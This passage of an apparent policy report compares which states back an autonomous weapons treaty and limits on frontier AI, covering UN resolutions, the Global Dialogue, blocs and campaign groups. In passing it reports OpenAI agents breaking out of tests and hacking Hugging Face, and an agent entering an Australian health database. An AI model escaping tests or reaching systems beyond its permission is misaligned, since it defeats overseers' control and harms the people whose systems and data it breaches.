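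Pakistan's behaviour in nuclear talks supports this reading. It has spent years blocking negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, arguing that the treaty would lock in India's larger stocks. Pakistan seems to support limits that would restrain India and resist those that would preserve India's lead. Its support for an autonomous weapons treaty could still be sincere, since wanting to restrain India gives it good reason to care about a forum that includes India. Løvold quotes its delegation telling the November conference that one decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

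On frontier AI, the Philippines is at level 2 because it signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It was not on the Call's launch list, but Singapore was, so belonging to ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, did not prevent a country from signing. Pakistan is at level 0 on signatures because it did not sign the Bletchley or Seoul texts and is not among the named signatories of the Call or the Paris Declaration.

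The Philippines has a better humanitarian record than Pakistan and has gone further, which seems to support the identity account, but it owes its level to two summits it attended. Pakistan's security reasoning could also lead it either way on frontier AI limits. It might welcome limits that slowed India down, or object to any rule that left today's leading developers in place.

### African and Latin American supporters compared

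| State | Level | Wording that supports it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 3 | Paris: a "common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models" | Speeches before Paris reach only level 1 |
| South Africa | 4 | Call: "explore creating an international institution" | Rests on one signature |
| Kenya | 4 (2 without the Call) | The same request in the Call; the Seoul statement's recognition of severe risks | Norway and Finland launched the text |
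| Philippines | 2 | The Bletchley and Seoul statements' recognition of severe risks | Asks for no rule on developers |
| Pakistan | 0 | None in the main texts | A single speech on frontier AI could raise it |

All three African states rank above Costa Rica, Mexico and Brazil, which are at level 2. But they are not a representative sample of Africa, since two of them were included because they signed the Call. Most of the continent's 54 UN members appear in neither of the 2026 texts.

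Signatures are a better way to compare the regions. By late September, press reports had named 24 countries that backed the Call, including 20 on the launch list and four that joined within days. Two are among Africa's 54 UN members, and none are among the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. If two of these 87 countries had signed at random, both would have been African about 38% of the time. If Sierra Leone's signature in Paris is counted as a third, the chance that all three would be African is about 23%, which is still too high to show a real difference between the regions.

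African and Latin American states signed at almost the same rate at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both texts, making up about 6% of African states. Two Latin American countries signed each text, also about 6% of their region. Any difference therefore appeared only in 2026, and the organisers' contacts could explain it just as well as a change in African opinion could.

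Governments from the two regions also made similar statements in the Security Council debate of December 2024. Guyana, in South America, welcomed a proposed network for building AI skills and asked for inclusive rules to reduce harmful uses. Kanu's speech for Sierra Leone balanced support for AI development and regulation in much the same way. Algeria was more specific, asking for "transparent protocols" for cooperation on AI safety and for developing countries to be "equal architects" of international arrangements. The statements are similar partly because Guyana coordinates with the Council's African members as a group.

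The clearest contrast is between individual leaders, who differ over where to negotiate. Brazil's President Lula wants the UN to make the rules. Bio also complains that others make the rules, but he was willing to sign a declaration at a meeting that Macron organised and leading AI companies attended. Ruto and Ramaphosa likewise accepted a text launched by two Nordic governments. These three African leaders have so far been more willing than Lula to seek influence outside the UN, but that does not show that they want stricter limits.

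## Negotiating positions: what these states ask for in UN talks on AI

In UN talks on AI, the states leading the campaign for an autonomous weapons treaty mention unequal access and concentrated power more often than dangerous models. This partly supports the claim that they put development first. But most of these complaints come from Brazil's President Lula, several of these states have said very little, and governments in general rank capacity-building above safety.

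### Four General Assembly texts on civilian AI

The General Assembly adopted four texts on civilian AI between March 2024 and August 2025, all without a vote. There is therefore no record of which states were for or against them, as there is for the weapons resolutions.

| Text | Who led it | On access | On risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | United States, with more than 120 co-sponsors | Help for developing countries to close digital divides | Encouragement to test systems before release and report flaws |
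| Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | China, with more than 140 co-sponsors | Training, shared knowledge and fair access to markets | A general wish for safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Sweden and Zambia led the talks | Options for a voluntary fund for capacity-building | A scientific panel to assess risks and opportunities |
| Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Costa Rica and Spain led the talks | A global dialogue tied to development goals | A yearly panel report that may not prescribe policy |

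The American resolution went furthest on risk. In it, governments encouraged testing before release and ways for outsiders to report flaws and incidents. It belongs at level 1 on the scale because governments only encouraged these steps and did not single out frontier models. It would have been at level 3 if the steps had been mandatory.

China's resolution was mostly about access. It called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which many analysts took as a complaint about American export controls on advanced chips.

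At least 67 of the UN's 193 members must have sponsored both resolutions, since one had more than 120 sponsors and the other more than 140 (120 + 140 − 193 = 67). The UN therefore did not split into a safety camp and an access camp, and a lead state's sponsorship of either resolution would reveal little about its priorities.

Governments agreed in principle in the Compact to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and Resolution 79/325 set up both. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the dialogue's purpose includes helping AI contribute to the UN's development goals and closing digital divides "between and within countries".

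The panel of 40 experts has still reported a good deal on frontier risk. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its first report. The experts found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

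In September the panel followed up with a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Costa Rica therefore helped create one of the UN's main sources of evidence on loss of control, although its own speeches have mostly been about other topics.

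### The first Global Dialogue

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Both country totals are far higher than the CCW's 128 parties.

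The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting and afterwards published a summary. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), outlines these areas, and the number of words on each gives a rough idea of the balance between them.

| Subject | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and wider effects of AI | 43 | 25% |
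| Capacity and digital divides | 47 | 28% |
| Human rights, including children's safety | 22 | 13% |
| International cooperation | 58 | 34% |
| Frontier risk | 0 | 0% |

The co-chairs mentioned risks once, in a clause about weighing them against opportunities. Harm to children was the only specific danger they named.

Secretary-General Guterres opened the Geneva meeting by asking for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to verify risks, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Safe AI was one of the four themes, and the organisers gave it three hours, compared with two for the session on capacity and access. But the co-chairs were looking for points of agreement, and common rules for frontier models could hardly have been one, since the American representative, Katie Strickland, emphasized adoption and economic growth.

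The best evidence for the development-first account comes from the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. However, the ranking treats governments as one group, so it does not show whether lead states differed from the rest or whether rich governments answered differently from poor ones.

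Paula Bogantes Zamora, who had represented Costa Rica as science minister in New Delhi that February, co-chaired the session on safe AI. In the United Nations transcript, a co-chair argues that creating trust requires evidence, safeguards and governance that works across borders, as well as principles. Governments had to volunteer to co-chair a session, though Costa Rica may not have picked the theme.

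Costa Rica also proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Interoperability here means countries keep their own rules but make them compatible. Chatham House suggests starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories, incident reports that other countries can use, and tests that work in several languages. If Costa Rica meant all of this, it nearly asked for the incident reporting that defines level 3. But making reports compatible does not oblige any developer to file one, so level 2 still seems right.

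### Themes in the lead states' own statements

Four lead states have discussed AI beyond autonomous weapons in UN forums in enough detail to compare. The sample has eight statements from September 2024 to September 2026: Brazilian President Lula's last three speeches to the General Assembly; Costa Rica's 2024 and 2025 speeches there and its proposal in Geneva; Sierra Leone's December 2024 speech to the Security Council; and Austria's 2025 submission on military AI. It leaves out a Costa Rican speech that repeated earlier points.

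| State | Statements | Unequal access or concentrated power | Catastrophic misuse or attacks on vital systems | Request for mandatory testing, reporting or thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Costa Rica | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sierra Leone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Equity appears in five statements and severe danger in two, or three if one counts Costa Rica's 2024 remark about autonomous systems with "transformative capabilities". None of the four governments asked the UN to impose a specific duty on frontier developers, although Austria later did so by joining the Call for Control.

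The five statements about equity differ in what they ask for. Sierra Leone wanted a fund and help with regulation, and Costa Rica warned about a divide between those with and without AI. Lula's three speeches were mainly about the power of a few companies and countries. Without Brazil, the count would be two statements on equity and two on severe danger. The sample is also small and uneven. It includes nothing from six of the ten lead states, and Austria was answering a question about military AI.

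### High-level week and the Security Council

In the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Guterres proposed an international framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to China Daily. Apart from Lula's speech, most of the best-known statements from developing countries came from countries other than the lead states.

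*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects remarks by 11 governments that week, none of them a lead state. Seven (Bangladesh, Barbados, DR Congo, India, Pakistan, South Africa and South Korea) asked for wider access, a greater say in the rules or the freedom to develop their own models. Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, Japan pointed to existing international principles, and Argentina and Nigeria argued against putting risk first. Jahangir and Hendrix chose which remarks to include and gave each government only a line or two, so a fuller reading might change these numbers.

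Nigeria's statement suggests that concern about autonomous weapons does not necessarily lead a state to favor limits on frontier AI. Nigeria belongs to the West African bloc whose delegates, meeting in Freetown, endorsed treaty negotiations, and it signed the Bletchley and Seoul statements on frontier AI. Yet its vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but put more stress on health, education and farming.

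On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members.

Panama was the only lead state among the Council's 15 members. News reports focused on the major powers and the executives and did not quote Panama, so they don't show whether it asked for limits. The other nine lead states had no seat, so their absence from the coverage doesn't indicate their views.

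The Security Council's permanent members agreed that there was a problem but disagreed about almost everything else. Xinhua's Chinese-language report summarizes all five positions. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that AI capabilities should advance no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control them, and wanted common rules under the UN. Britain asked for transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents. China wanted equal attention to development and security.

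The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia supported human control over AI but wanted each state to decide on it for itself and any international dialogue to be based on consensus. Both states thus resisted international control of frontier AI much as they had resisted binding rules on weapons, but neither had to block anything because the Council was not negotiating a text.

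Pakistan supports an autonomous weapons treaty. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said in a speech that his country took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that safety measures could exclude countries from the technology, and wanted universal UN forums to deal with the whole subject. According to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), he also asked for guardrails and regulations, and welcomed the recognition that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely.

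This speech raises Pakistan from level 0 to level 2. Dar treated uncontrolled AI as a danger to everyone and was open to slower development, but he did not propose a test, a threshold or a halt. He also did not treat access as a reason to ignore the danger. He objected to a few companies or governments deciding how to manage it.

DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, made a similar point in the same meeting, saying that developing countries should not have to accept standards they had little part in writing (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). A government can hold this view and still want strict standards.

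Recent incidents may have mattered more to some governments than these arguments. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. If his government knew this when it signed the Call two days earlier, it had a concrete reason to sign, whatever its views on autonomous weapons.

### The G77, the African Union and BRICS

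Many developing countries negotiate through blocs, whose positions on AI emphasize access much more than limits. The largest bloc is the G77, which has more than 130 members and usually speaks jointly with China. At the group's Havana summit in September 2023, leaders rejected "technological monopolies" and asked for open and fair conditions for developing technology.

Five of the ten lead states (Brazil, Costa Rica, Panama, the Philippines and Sierra Leone) belong to the G77, compared with about 69% of all UN members. The lead states are therefore a richer group than the UN as a whole, so if they do put development first, it is not because poor countries are overrepresented among them.

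The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up and govern, took a position similar to the G77's at the July dialogue. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the centre asked governments to carry out their existing commitments, with funding and measurable progress. The request is partly a complaint that governments have not kept earlier promises.

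The African Union's continental AI strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, lists reducing risks as one of five priorities, alongside using AI's benefits, building skills and infrastructure, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. Sierra Leone is the only African lead state.

BRICS began as a group of four large emerging economies (Brazil, Russia, India and China) and has since expanded. In 2025, when Brazil chaired the group, its leaders adopted a statement on AI governance at their summit in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, and stressed open-source cooperation, fair access and national sovereignty over digital technology.

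As chair, Brazil had more influence over this text than over most, and the text closely matches Lula's speeches. But Russia and India, which both oppose a weapons treaty, also had to agree to it. Their agreement shows that governments on opposite sides of the weapons debate can share a position on civilian AI, especially on access and sovereignty.

A bloc's statement is weak evidence of what any one member wants. A government that wants mandatory testing may accept a text without it to keep the group together, then sign something stronger elsewhere. South Africa belongs to all three groups and still signed the Call.

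### Do equity and limits compete?

Limited staff time is one reason to think that seeking computing power competes with negotiating testing rules. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, governments could attend the G7 summit, the UN dialogue, two other UN meetings in Geneva and China's AI conference in Shanghai. A foreign ministry with one official for AI cannot prepare properly for all of these. If that official focuses on a fund for computing power, the ministry may have nobody to negotiate testing rules.

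The Geneva timetable only partly supports this argument. The sessions on safety and human rights ran at the same time, so a lone delegate had to miss one. But the session on access was held the previous afternoon, so the same delegate could have attended both it and the safety session. Lack of staff forces governments to drop some subjects, but it doesn't determine which ones.

Fear of being denied technology is a stronger argument. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. A government in that last group may suspect that limits on training new models would preserve the current ranking, just as some see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as preserving the advantage of the nuclear powers.

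Governments also have recent reasons to doubt that their access will last. Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings briefing with Tanner and colleagues, wrote in July that a Trump administration embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged American hopes of exporting AI. A country that has built public services on a foreign model could lose access to it through a decision in Washington, and may therefore see a proposal for more international control as another threat to that access.

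However, the panel's figures also weaken the case against limits. A rule for the very largest training runs would mostly restrict developers in the United States and China. Countries without the computers for such runs would give up little now, though they might lose the chance to catch up later or have to wait longer for useful products. How much they would lose depends on the limit's design, particularly whether it applies equally to everyone and whether the threshold can change.

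Supporters of limits can also reply that richer countries could pay for training, computing power and testing centres if all participants accepted common rules on testing and incident reports in exchange. The Montreal Protocol worked in a similar way. The exchange could also improve safety directly, since more countries could examine models and notice problems.

Help with evaluation is the easiest part to agree on because it serves both purposes. In *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*, a report by the German political foundation KAS, experts argue that countries cannot effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build. This is probably too strong, since a health ministry can test a medicine it could not invent. But a regulator still needs skilled staff, access to the model and enough computing power to run tests, and many countries have none of these.

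Common rules could also help developers in poorer countries. Chatham House points out that shared evaluation methods would let them show that a product complies in several markets without paying for certification in each. A small company in Nairobi or San José may benefit more from a single accepted test than from a general promise of access.

The company executives at the Security Council differed on how to combine access with control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems so that states could assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted wider use of open-source AI, to spread capabilities beyond a few companies and countries. Open-source access is harder to offer in exchange for limits, because a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous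 model once others have copied its weights.

The trade also needs funding. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised recommendations for a global fund. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN capacity-building network, but without much money the network would give states little reason to accept new rules.

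UN agencies already run many small programmes. A survey in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* found 623 capacity-building initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one agency. Tools and research papers were much more common than training. This support doesn't seem to depend on what the receiving government does about AI safety, so it could meet some of the demand for access without securing any agreement on limits.

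The United States would be the most difficult partner. It has most of the computing power and rejects global governance of AI. Norway and Finland can offer training and money, but they cannot promise access to American models or chips.

### The Call's access clause as a test

The Call for Control includes a small version of this trade, pairing stronger oversight with access to AI's benefits and to trusted evaluation. If such an offer were enough to persuade developing countries, one would expect many of them to have signed.

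By late September, few G77 members had signed. Of the 24 named signatories, five belong to the group: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. That is about 4% of the G77's UN members, compared with 32% of other UN members (19 of 60). Three of the five are rich, so only Kenya and South Africa clearly needed the help on offer.

The organisers' choice of whom to contact could explain much of this gap, as it could for Latin America, so the figures do not show that developing countries rejected the trade. Still, few of them had yet joined the Call, despite its access clause and even though it was open to all.

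South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, spoke to the General Assembly three days after his president had signed. He wanted Africa to have "a stake in shaping the rules" for AI, and linked this to the continent's minerals, which he thought African countries should process themselves. He did not mention testing in the remarks that Jahangir and Hendrix quote. This fits the idea that access mattered more to South Africa than testing, but the government was still willing to ask for mandatory testing.

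Pakistan was not a named signatory of the Call, although two days after the launch Dar described almost exactly the fear that the access clause addresses. He announced instead that Pakistan was joining China's World AI Cooperation Organization as a founding member. By July, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish that organization, about as many as had endorsed the Call by early November.

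Pakistan has close ties with China and might have joined China's new organization regardless of what Norway and Finland offered. Still, China was offering a place in that organization, while the Call contained two brief passages on access and no money. A serious test of the trade would need a named fund, a number of testing centres or guaranteed access to certain models, in return for rules that recipients had helped to write.

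Costa Rica and Panama, both lead states, joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in June 2026. They might hesitate to endorse controls that the US government dislikes. But Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined at the same time and still asked for limits by signing the Call in September.

### Civilian talks and weapons diplomats

The two 2024 resolutions, the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI. This makes agreement easier, because governments can discuss schools, hospitals and chatbots without revealing anything about their armed forces. It also gives ambassadors who work on autonomous weapons no formal reason to attend.

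In its submission to the dialogue, the Brussels think tank CFG criticized the lack of connection with parallel discussions in the General Assembly's First Committee. It proposed a reporting line to the UN's disarmament office. This would pass information between the two tracks, but it would not give weapons diplomats a role in negotiating rules for frontier models.

Autonomous weapons and frontier AI probably stay separate in UN talks more because different ministries handle them than because of the mandate. The July dialogue took place in Geneva, about eight weeks before the September session of the CCW's expert group, which also meets there. Disarmament diplomats based in the city could have attended without travelling. But governments such as Germany and Costa Rica sent ministers responsible for digital affairs or science, who had little reason to bring up weapons.

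Speakers can raise military AI even at meetings about civilian AI. Guterres reminded the Geneva meeting that it was about "civilian AI", but also called for a ban on killer robots. Costa Rica's ambassador Maritza Chan Valverde worked on both subjects in New York. The Security Council is not restricted to civilian AI, and Dar asked at its September meeting for practical measures to manage the risks of both military AI and foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which many products run.

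Pakistan raised military AI again in the Security Council in November, insisting that decisions on nuclear weapons must stay under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). It could raise both subjects there because it had a seat. Panama also had one, but Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico did not.

States that oppose a weapons treaty have readily taken part in the civilian track. Estonia's ambassador co-chaired the 2026 dialogue, and South Korea's will co-chair the next one with the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis. That dialogue will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The lead states all have missions there that deal with the General Assembly's weapons resolutions each autumn, so they could send diplomats from those missions at little cost. The UN has not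 yet scheduled a later dialogue.

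## Organisations that press the same governments on both causes

Campaign groups have so far done little to get governments that support the weapons treaty to support limits on frontier AI too. The organisations most closely associated with the treaty, Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross, do not ask for such limits. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants both, but mostly campaigns for them separately. Of the six governments that sponsored a forum on autonomous weapons with FLI in September 2026, only Austria was a named signatory of the Call for Control by the end of that week.

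### What each organisation asks for

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, concentrates on the use of force. The website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* describes its policy as a "call for new international law to ensure human control over force". It also campaigns against "digital dehumanisation", the idea that technology reduces the value of human beings, which could easily extend to civilian AI. But in its August 2026 paper for governments, it kept to the Geneva process and urged states to start negotiating from the expert group's text.

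The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has an even narrower focus. In June 2026 it asked states to strengthen the expert group's draft, pass a General Assembly resolution on the urgency of negotiations, and launch those negotiations in November. It discussed AI only as something that makes weapons less predictable. On the scale used for governments, both organisations would be at level 0.

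FLI would be at level 5, with stricter demands than any lead state has made. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

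His demand that governments close their markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements especially suits countries without frontier developers. Austria or Mexico cannot stop research in California, but either could refuse to let a company sell its models within its borders. A ban would cut off the country's own hospitals and businesses from those models, so it would test a government's commitment much better than signing the Call.

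The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, address both subjects in more general terms. *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) warns that armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons too early and that the biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic". The signatories wanted governments to regulate AI companies but proposed no test or threshold, which puts their position at level 2. They also wanted "AI safety" to cover social, political and economic effects, which is closer to what Brazil and Costa Rica say about AI than to FLI's demand for a halt.

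### The New York forum of September 2026

On 23 September, during the General Assembly's high-level week, ministers, UN officials and campaigners met at Nigeria House in New York to call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the sponsoring governments as Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. The UN human rights office, the Red Cross, The Elders and the institute itself also sponsored the meeting. Five of the six governments are lead states.

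| Sponsoring government | Lead state | Named as a signatory of the Call by 24 September | Joined the October proposal for negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mexico | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | No | No | No |
| Philippines | Yes | No | No |

None of the six sponsors was on the launch list published two days earlier by Finland's president. Press reports named Austria as a signatory the day after the forum. Only two of the countries that Perspektif counted on 25 September were still unnamed, so at most two of the other five sponsors could have joined by that date. One signatory out of six gives an overlap ratio of 1.3, but six UN members picked at random would include at least one of the 24 more than half the time.

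Frontier AI does not seem to have been a theme of the forum. FLI quotes five speakers, all of whom talked about weapons. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said the November conference "must now decide to begin negotiations". Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, wanted rules that kept meaningful human control and assured states that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests. Someone may have mentioned frontier models in passing, but FLI was lobbying governments about them that week and would have had good reason to report any mention.

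The Security Council was discussing loss of control over AI on the same day, so the subject was not obscure. FLI itself kept the two causes separate. On 28 September it published its report on the forum and a response to the Call within minutes of each other, and neither text mentions the other's subject. In the response, *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the leaders' request for an international institution but wanted binding oversight and investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. In November, while the review conference on autonomous weapons was meeting in Geneva, FLI released another statement on frontier AI, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

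Nigeria's part in the forum shows why campaigners might want to keep the subjects separate. It provided the building and sent its defence minister to support a weapons treaty in the same week that its vice president argued against putting AI risk first. Nigeria might not have hosted the forum if it had also called for a halt to some AI development.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI developers and users must not cross under any circumstances, and to back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The French AI safety group CeSIA and the think tank The Future Society manage the call. More than 200 prominent people signed it when it began in September 2025. They included 10 Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists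 urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The organisers now count more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations as signatories.

No government is on the list. Four signatories once led countries: Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Mary Robinson of Ireland, Francisco Sagasti of Peru and Enrico Letta of Italy. Of those countries, only Ireland is a named signatory of the Call for Control. A few signatories hold public posts, but they signed as individuals. One is a special adviser to Nigeria's education minister, and her signature evidently did not decide her government's position. Two research institutes in Beijing also signed, but that does not commit China.

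The list overlaps little with the weapons campaign. Neither Stop Killer Robots nor the Red Cross is listed, though Peace Movement Aotearoa, a New Zealand peace group, is. Santos and Robinson belong to The Elders, which did not sign as a group.

Even so, the organisers' examples of red lines include a ban on autonomous weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and a ban on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation. The campaign does not endorse any particular list, so a lead state could truthfully say that it supports an AI red line and mean only the one on weapons.

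The organisers suggested that governments could meet the deadline through a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or through treaty talks launched by a group of ministers. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) noted in September that no agreement existed with four months to go. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration launched such talks or set a red line.

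### The UN rights chief's call

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made both demands in one speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. According to the UN's transcript, *Volker Türk opening statement* (Türk, 2026), he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and he joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement. If those reports are right, the weapons campaign now has identifiable victims, which it lacked at the start.

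Later in the speech, he shared the fear that AI in general could threaten humanity's existence, and said that AI that escapes its testing environment "is AI that is too powerful". He wanted, at a minimum, agreed red lines and independent verification, which is level 4. A week later, in a paper that Brakel cites, Türk went further and urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe.

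Türk addressed his request for red lines to the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains, which means chiefly the United States and China, along with countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. He needed to persuade these governments more than those of Austria, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone. The Next Web also points out that the Human Rights Council cannot bind states.

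Secretary-General António Guterres linked the two causes in July, and UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* presented his remarks as a single appeal. UN officials can combine the causes more easily than diplomats because they do not have to protect a position in the Geneva talks, but they cannot commit any government to what they ask for.

### Whether to join the causes

The main argument for a joint campaign is that the states leading on autonomous weapons already form a suitable coalition to start a campaign on frontier AI. The organisers of the Global Call cite the landmine and nuclear bans as proof that "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society" can produce binding rules without the largest military powers. Most of the lead states on autonomous weapons have joined both bans, and their diplomats already argue for human control of machines.

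Supporters of red lines disagree about how far to rely on the weapons talks. In December 2025 The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed discussion in London. According to the group's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, several of them saw the UN talks on autonomous weapons as "the primary institutional venue" for red lines on military AI, and wanted to present those red lines as interpretations of the existing laws of war. Others worried that the non-democratic states in those talks would cause "diplomatic stalemates or dilutions". The weak mandate from Geneva in November suggests that their concern was reasonable.

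Even the first group was discussing weapons, not taking civilian models to Geneva. Most participants preferred gradual steps over waiting for an ambitious treaty. These steps included safety conditions in government purchasing and template laws that countries could adapt. Weapons campaigners have pursued a treaty since 2013, so the two movements differ on strategy as well as subject.

The weapons groups argue for separate campaigns mainly by example. The ICRC bases its argument on the laws of war and on weapons that it says "are here – and spreading fast". By contrast, the Global Call relies partly on forecasts, including one with a median estimate of 2027 for AI that can replicate itself across the internet. If 2027 passed without this happening, opponents of a joint campaign could use the failed forecast to attack the weapons treaty too. This objection has weakened somewhat since the attack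 on Hugging Face, as the argument for red lines "now rests partly on incident reports", according to The Next Web.

A joint campaign could also blur the treaty's purpose. The organisers' sample red line covers only weapons "used for killing a human". A government that adopted it might think it had dealt with the problem while ignoring the half of the two-tier approach that limits other autonomous weapons, such as those aimed at vehicles or buildings.

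Treaty supporters would also run a diplomatic risk by asking for licences on civilian models, because this would make the American objection to centralized control of AI more convincing.

Weapons campaigners can use arguments from the frontier AI debate without taking these risks. The ICRC did so in November, when it argued that AI acting beyond its developers' control made a weapons treaty more urgent. This gave it a topical argument for a treaty it was already seeking. Frontier AI campaigners need more from the weapons coalition because they want its governments to take on a second cause. A joint campaign would therefore probably help frontier AI campaigners more than it would help the weapons treaty.

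### Whether lobbying has changed any government's position

There is no clear case of a campaign group persuading a lead state to back frontier AI limits. In the best account of how the Call spread, leaders recruited each other. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article, that Norway's prime minister texted Canada's and had a reply within 10 minutes: "Of course. We're in." Governments also influenced each other on weapons, as Costa Rica influenced Sierra Leone.

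Austria is the government most plausibly influenced by a group. It chose Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, as keynote speaker in Vienna in 2024, and it joined the Call within days of sponsoring the forum with FLI. But France, Luxembourg and Romania joined at about the same time without sponsoring the forum, and the other five sponsors were not named as signatories. Austria's ties to other EU governments explain the timing at least as well as FLI's influence does.

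The organisers of the Global Call have talked to diplomats from more than 20 countries, and they name seven countries whose representatives attended their workshops: Brazil, Britain, Canada, Denmark, India, Japan and Singapore. Canada, Denmark and Singapore later signed the Call for Control, a much higher rate than among UN members in general. But governments that care about AI safety are more likely to attend a workshop on it, so the meetings may not have changed anyone's mind. Of the seven, only Brazil is a lead state, and Britain, India and Japan oppose a weapons treaty, so the campaign has evidently not built its contacts around the weapons coalition.

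After the Global Call's launch, its organisers and another AI safety group also used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), dated 24 September, to ask more governments to join the Call and to urge that talks on international thresholds open immediately. FLI was among the 22 organisations that had signed the statement by 28 September, but the Red Cross, The Elders and Stop Killer Robots were not. A few more countries joined the Call by early November, but nothing connects those additions to the statement, and leaders were still recruiting each other at the time.

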